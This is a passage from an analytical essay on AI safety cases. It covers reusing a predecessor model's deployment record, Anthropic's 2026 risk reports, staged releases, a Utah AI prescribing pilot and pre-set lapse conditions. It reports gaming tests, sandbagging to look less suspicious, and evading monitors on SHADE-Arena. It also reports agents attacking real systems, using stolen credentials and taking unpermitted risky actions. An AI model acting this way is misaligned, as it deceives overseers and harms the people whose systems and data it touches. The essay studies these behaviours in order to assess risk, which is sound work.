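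Anthropic called this the biggest challenge for its assessments. It discarded unrealistic test material, used the instructions and tools its staff use, and reran most of its important tests while suppressing internal signals associated with being tested. It concluded that awareness of being tested had a moderate effect on Opus 4.6, mainly on how readily the model helped with misuse, and that the problem was under control at that level of capability. METR thought the models could probably still recognise artificial scenarios. It didn't consider the clean results very informative without a deeper study of how often this happened and how it changed the models' behaviour.

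The best argument for using a deployment record is that a model that behaves well only in tests should eventually misbehave in real work. Anthropic reported no major changes in earlier models' behaviour between testing and use. Problems that users noticed, such as Sonnet 3.7 writing code that passed tests without solving the underlying task, had generally shown up in testing first.

Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In the 2026 incidents, evaluators told models that they were in a simulation, and the models attacked real systems. A model that takes more risks when it believes it is in a simulation could look worse in tests than in ordinary use, but it could also do real harm if someone wrongly tells it that real systems are simulated.

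### Why Mythos Preview got less benefit from the record

In April 2026, Anthropic had to assess Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than Opus 4.6 at programming and cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledged that the gap in capabilities was larger than between earlier releases, so it gave the continuity argument less weight. It still used the argument because Anthropic believed that the parts of development that matter most for a model's goals had changed less than the model's capabilities, though the company withheld some of the details from the public.

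The update also stated the argument more carefully, beginning with the claim that models up to Opus 4.6 could not hide coherent harmful goals across so much use. If so, s was high for those models, and their clean records were good evidence about the training process. This reasoning can hold even if Mythos Preview could hide such goals, because it relies on the weakness of the earlier models. But it can't show whether the same process still produces harmless goals in a much stronger model.

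Mythos Preview was somewhat better at hiding than its predecessors. When it wrote long reasoning on SHADE-Arena, it succeeded unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models had almost never done so. When told to act only if confident, it attempted only one of the tasks and succeeded in about 35% of those attempts. The same instruction lowered its success rate on a second, similar test, so the improvement may have been chance. In other tests, it was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret and at performing an action at a set low frequency. Anthropic found these results surprising but thought the model was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately, though it found one transcript in which the model chose a worse answer to look less suspicious.

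An error in training made the models' reasoning harder to rely on. In 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the program that assigned rewards had access to the model's private reasoning. Monitors depend on that reasoning to detect bad intentions, but training may have rewarded the models for reasoning that looked good. Anthropic didn't know whether the error had a significant effect.

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model the company had released. Anthropic still rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", because the model was more capable and worked with less supervision. It concluded that equally good behaviour in a much more capable model would mean more risk. A developer comparing N with P should reason the same way, because a good score on the same tests doesn't offset the risk from new capabilities.

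The update had no table of coverage tests. Anthropic said only that it would probably repeat its analysis for any training run that could plausibly change the result. This avoids relying on an old report for too long, but it gives outsiders fewer ways to check whether a new model should have had a new assessment. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to only a small number of outside customers, which reduced the immediate risk but left less evidence from outside use for assessing the next model.

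### Arguing from a stronger model to a weaker one

New releases are not always more capable than every earlier model. For a less capable model such as Opus 4.8, Anthropic can argue instead that the assessment of a stronger model also covers it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concentrates on the company's two most capable models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, and discusses the others in about a page.

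This argument avoids the main weakness of continuity. If a stronger model couldn't hide a harmful goal or carry out a complex plan unnoticed, a weaker one probably can't either.

Like the EU's test for similar models, this argument is less convincing about what the weaker model will try to do than about what it can do. The weaker model may also have more customers, fewer restrictions or less monitoring. A developer who relies on this argument should use the stronger model's results as evidence about the weaker model's abilities, and test the weaker model's behaviour separately.

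### The August report and the incidents

By August 2026, continuity had become one of four reasons Anthropic gave for the larger claim that its models were very unlikely to have severe harmful tendencies that operated across most situations without anyone knowing. Anthropic graded each reason in words.

| Reason | What Anthropic concluded from it |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Claude models | Such tendencies are unlikely |
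| Experiments with training designed to produce harmful models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |
| All four together | Very unlikely |

The step from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" is justified if the reasons could not all fail together. But the first and last reasons both depend on the models lacking strong covert capabilities. Anthropic's first claim was that the models were unlikely to have such capabilities, and the first limitation it listed was that their covert capabilities might be stronger than it believed. It also listed the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, which would undermine the fifth step of the continuity argument.

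Evaluation awareness was a third limitation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledged its models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers thought. The models might also understand more than expected about how people were monitoring them, which would make it less certain that they couldn't exploit gaps. Either possibility would raise h.

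It had also become harder to judge how similar a new model was to earlier ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. If the tests can't measure the difference between two models, the company can't use them to show that the difference is small.

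Axios also reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security, the models' biased reasoning, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It did not find that the models were pursuing a hidden goal, so the third step of the continuity argument, that there were no signs of coherent harmful goals, could still be true.

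The incidents weakened the second step more. Anthropic had expected to see warning signs, but it missed several serious ones and found all four incidents only when it went looking. The fourth involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and took place before Anthropic published its report on that model, but the company didn't find it until August. If the incidents were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of noticing such an event at the time would be 53%. They were not fully independent, since one partner had built all the evaluations involved, and the chance may be higher in everyday use.

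This matters more for a model that behaves badly only in rare situations than for one that constantly pursues a harmful goal, which would give monitors many chances to catch it. Anthropic had always described its case against rare misbehaviour as weaker.

The models' faults were not new either. Anthropic noted that it had described both in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes with its models. In February it had reported that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without permission and had aggressively collected login credentials during internal trials, but it judged such overeagerness unlikely to contribute to sabotage. Mythos 5 later used stolen credentials in one of the incidents, so a bad trait had carried over from an earlier model. A developer who argues that N will resemble P should apply the same reasoning to P's known faults.

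It is hard to say whether "low" was the right new rating, because Anthropic has not attached numbers to its ratings. In the pilot report, it explained that its authors did not understand the possible routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability. The calculation for a clean record still shows how sensitive the result can be to s. Suppose an assessor had put s at 95% before the incidents and lowered it to 50% afterwards. If the initial chance of a hidden goal was 10%, the chance after a clean record would rise from 0.6% to 5.3%, although nobody had found such a goal in any model.

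METR reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could again have vetoed publication. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

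METR had much more access to non-public data when it reviewed the part about AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's planned investigation of the incidents could provide an outside estimate of how often Anthropic's monitoring misses a serious event, which neither review was designed to provide.

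## Releasing in stages and withdrawing the claim

METR's confidence in Opus 4.6 came partly from weeks of public use, and a developer can get that kind of evidence only by releasing a system. Releasing it in stages limits the harm if the safety claim is wrong. N might begin with 1,000 tasks for a few customers who keep good backups, with a person approving every deletion. It would get more work and access only as its own record grows.

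### Replacing P's record with N's own

Suppose the developer has defended a discount weight of 0.10 for P's record, so that the record counts as 300,000 tasks. Each task that N completes for customers without a severe event counts in full, as long as someone would have noticed such an event.

| N's clean tasks for customers | 95% upper bound from these tasks alone | P's share of all the tasks that count |
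|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 75% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |

After 300,000 clean tasks, the developer can drop P's record altogether, and it no longer matters whether P was a good guide.

A task counts as clean only after enough time has passed for a problem to be noticed. If N's use doubles every week and leaks take four weeks to notice, only a sixteenth of its tasks are old enough to count. Slower growth would give the developer more usable evidence at each decision.

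The first tasks are the riskiest, because accident-free use has not yet reduced the chance that the safety claim is wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The assessor still needs to see about 1,000 demands without an accident before the expected failure rate drops below one in 10,000.

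Given the earlier 5% doubt about whether P is a valid guide, the worst-case expected rate for N's first task is about 51 severe events per million. The rate falls to 7.3 per million after 3,000 customer tasks without a severe event, and to 1.6 per million after 30,000. Because the rate is highest at the start, the developer should limit the number of early tasks and keep their stakes low.

### Bootstrapping confidence from safe operation

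Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, work out how large each stage can be. They ask how much longer a system can run before the chance of any accident exceeds an agreed level, such as 5%, instead of trying to show that its failure rate is below some limit.

Their basic model assumes that every task carries the same independent chance of an accident, and that neither the system nor its use changes. Before release, the assessor must also have some confidence f that the system has no dangerous faults and will never cause an accident. In the worst case, all the remaining doubt falls on a single failure rate, and Bayes' rule gives

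confidence in no accident = [f + (1 − f)x^(1+k)] / [f + (1 − f)x]

Here k is the amount of future use divided by the amount of past use, and x is the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past use without an accident. Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest confidence.

Suppose f is 92% and the assessor asks about five times as much use as there has been so far. The worst value of x is about 0.69. Such a fault would probably have stayed hidden until now, but has only an 11% chance of staying hidden through the whole period. The formula gives

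(0.92 + 0.08 × 0.11) / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.69) ≈ 95%

After two months without an accident, a pilot with a fixed number of vehicles could run for another ten months with at most a 5% risk of an accident.

| Future use, as a multiple of past use | Confidence needed before release for 95% confidence in no accident |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

The last row shows the limit of the method. To be 95% sure about a period 100 times as long as the record, the assessor must have been about 95% sure from the start. But an assessor who starts with only moderate confidence can still justify a small next step.

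The permitted amount runs out sooner when use is growing. If a factory adds vehicles to a fleet at a constant rate, the fleet will complete another five times its past use in only about 1.45 times the past period. Use of software can grow much faster. If N completes 3,000 clean tasks in a pilot and the developer then opens it to a million tasks a month, N will complete the 15,000 further tasks permitted in about 11 hours.

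Nobody could credibly claim that a coding agent has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues suggest that the method still works approximately if the reviewer is confident that the rate of severe events is low enough to add almost nothing to the risk over the period. Suppose a reviewer is 82% sure that N causes at most one severe event per 10 million tasks. Each stage can then be as large as all the clean use before it, so six doublings take N from 1,000 tasks to 64,000. A reviewer who is only 50% sure would allow each stage to add a fifth of the clean use so far, and reaching the same total would take 23 stages. The approximation gets worse as use grows, so the developer eventually needs other evidence that the rate is low.

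In the basic model, a single accident reduces confidence to zero because it disproves the belief that the system never fails. An update can also invalidate the calculation, unless the developer can show that the update made nothing worse. The sample matters too, since testing a car only in summer provides little evidence about its safety in winter. N's first customers are likely to be careful volunteers, so their record may not apply to customers who give N full access and never read the changes it makes.

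Philip Koopman, the driverless car researcher, objects to the whole approach. In a talk called *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argued that bootstrapping from test driving alone, or relying on arguments that a system is "probably perfect", exposes other road users to undue risk. He thinks phased releases of updates have the same problem, and he would bootstrap on the safety case instead. His objection is strong where a developer treats a clean pilot as a substitute for a reason to expect safety, since the table shows that the method permits almost no further use without substantial confidence beforehand. It is weaker against staging a release that already has a good case behind it, because releasing the system to everyone at once would expose more people. Even so, the people at risk in the first stage should have agreed to it, which is easier to arrange for N's customers than for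 pedestrians.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is running a staged release of an AI system that prescribes medicine. In October 2026, the state let the startup Nolla Health begin a one-year pilot of an app that issues first-time prescriptions for acne. The app scores photographs of the patient's face, considers their medical history and selects a treatment.

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that in Utah's pilot of an AI app that prescribes acne treatment, physicians check every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions itself and physicians review them afterwards. After that, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that to move to the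 next stage, the app must also agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", cases in which it should refer an ineligible patient to a physician.

If none of the first 100 patients suffers a particular harm, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3%. If none of the first 500 does, the bound falls to about 0.6%.

| True rate of the harm | Chance of no cases in 100 patients | Chance of no cases in 500 patients |
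|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

A pilot with no serious injuries would be good evidence that the app seriously injures fewer than one patient in 20. It could not rule out a dangerous allergic reaction in one patient in 1,000, or a harm that appears only after the follow-up ends, such as a skin cancer that the app mistook for acne.

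Utah deals with rare harms mainly by limiting what the app can do. The app can choose from only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot excludes severe acne and patients who are pregnant or have weakened immunity, and that Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. These limits make it plausible, before the app treats its first patient, that severe harm will be rare, which results from 500 patients could not establish.

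But the exclusions work only if the app applies them, and the pilot will test that on few patients. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the app catches all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of such cases, at 95% confidence. If 50 of the first 500 should trigger one and the app catches them all, the bound falls to about 6%. An app could also pass the 95% agreement rule by luck. One that agrees with physicians 92% of the time would have an 18% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. The rule also counts a harmless difference of opinion the same as a dangerous prescription.

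The first stage protects patients, but their outcomes are then evidence about the app and the physicians together. To learn about the app alone, the state needs a record of what the app would have prescribed without the review. N's developer needs the same kind of record, including every refused request, while people approve N's deletions. In Utah's last stage, an error that only a reviewer would notice has about a one-in-ten chance of being caught, so another 5,000 patients would add only about as much evidence about such errors as 500 patients whose prescriptions were all reviewed.

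Nolla also has indirect evidence. Its chief medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports over 96% agreement with doctors in the company's internal tests. If the 96% figure covers all 10,000 cases, there could have been as many as 400 disagreements, and their severity matters more than their number.

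An earlier Utah pilot shows that a state can narrow permission without ending it. In the pilot, the startup Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) puts the number of eligible drugs at 190. After the state's medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it, Utah kept the pilot but removed two drugs.

### Writing the lapse conditions in advance

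A developer should decide before release what would end or narrow its claim, because after an incident it will have strong reasons to explain the incident away. The EU's six-month deadline for replacing a lost reference model and Anthropic's tests for whether an old report covers a new model are examples of such conditions. N's might look like this:

| Change | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| A severe event in P or another source system | Recalculate, and suspend the claim if N could have the same fault |
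| A new version of N's model | Restart N's own count, unless tests justify keeping part of it |
| New tools or a new kind of customer | Exclude those tasks until they have evidence of their own |
| A fall in the detection rate | Recalculate, going back to the last check that found the old rate |

A single event in a source system can be enough to make the claim lapse. At a weight of 0.10, P's clean record and N's 3,000 clean tests give a bound of 1 in 101,000, which is barely low enough to support the claim. If a customer then discovers an old leak by P, the bound rises to about 1 in 95,000 and the claim lapses, even before anyone checks whether N has the same fault.

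A fall in detection is easy to miss because it reduces the number of recorded events, which looks like an improvement. The developer can check for it by staging 20 leaks a month. If monitors normally catch 30% of staged leaks, the developer could suspend the claim whenever monitors catch two or fewer in a month. That would happen by chance in about 4% of months if the detection rate stayed at 30%, and in about two-thirds of months if it fell to 10%.

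Engineers call a safety case dynamic if developers keep updating it in this way. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, takes this approach. It uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to particular claims in the safety case. Lee and colleagues similarly propose linking claims about AI to live measurements and storing each approved version in a registry so that auditors can trace changes. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) goes further and proposes a way to update confidence in a safety argument while the system is running.

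The most useful indicators occur more often than the harm. In the earlier example, P's filter blocked five destructive commands per 100,000 tasks. If N normally has the same rate, the developer could set the threshold at 12 in any 100,000 tasks. N would reach that threshold by chance in about 0.5% of 100,000-task periods, but would reach it in 82% of them if the rate of destructive commands tripled. Severe events are so rare that a tripling in their rate could go unnoticed for far longer. The developer still has to argue that blocked commands and severe events rise together.

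The records behind an indicator also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied safety monitors that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They found that a log that records failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. Nor can an assessor observe what would have happened without an intervention, so a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that the car needed to brake. For N, the developer should record whether each filter error blocked a harmless command or let a destructive one through, and keep enough data to replay blocked commands in a copy of the system.

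Counting different kinds of work separately prevents easy tasks from hiding a problem in hard ones. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate failure probability for machine learning components in each situation. N's cloud jobs should likewise have their own count and lapse conditions, so that a bad week of cloud jobs can end N's access to cloud accounts without ending its ordinary programming work.

### One severe event in N's first 50,000 tasks

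Suppose N destroys a customer's database during its first 50,000 tasks for customers, with no other severe event. The 95% upper bound is now the rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing one event or none:

(1 + 50,000p) × e^(−50,000p) = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.74/50,000

That is about 1 in 10,500, almost ten times the rate N's claim allows. If monitoring catches only 30% of severe events, the bound is about 1 in 3,200.

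The claim needs evidence that the rate of severe events is below one per 100,000 tasks, and after this event N's own record no longer provides it. The claim could still be true. An agent with a rate of exactly one per 100,000 would have a 39% chance of causing at least one severe event in 50,000 tasks.

P's record shouldn't be used to justify keeping the claim, however long it is. At the agreed weight of 0.10, the combined bound is about 1 in 74,000, which is still over the limit. Raising the weight to 0.15 would bring it back within the limit, and counting P's record in full would give 1 in 640,000. But those weights assume that N behaves like P, and the event is a reason to doubt that. If N's rate were one per million, the highest rate consistent with P's record, there would be only a 5% chance of any severe event in 50,000 tasks.

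If the developer leaves N unchanged, it needs about 424,000 more clean tasks to support the claim from N's record alone. If it repairs N, the repaired system counts as a new version and needs 300,000 clean tasks, unless the developer can show that the repair made nothing else worse. That is hard to show for a machine-learning system. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to such systems may just move the failure rate up and down.

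In the meantime, if detection is close to perfect, the developer can still defend a weaker claim of fewer than one severe event per 10,000 tasks. It should tell customers about the change and again require a person's approval for deletions. Some customers will accept the higher limit for work on data they can restore. Others gave N access because of the original claim and should be able to withdraw that access or return to P.
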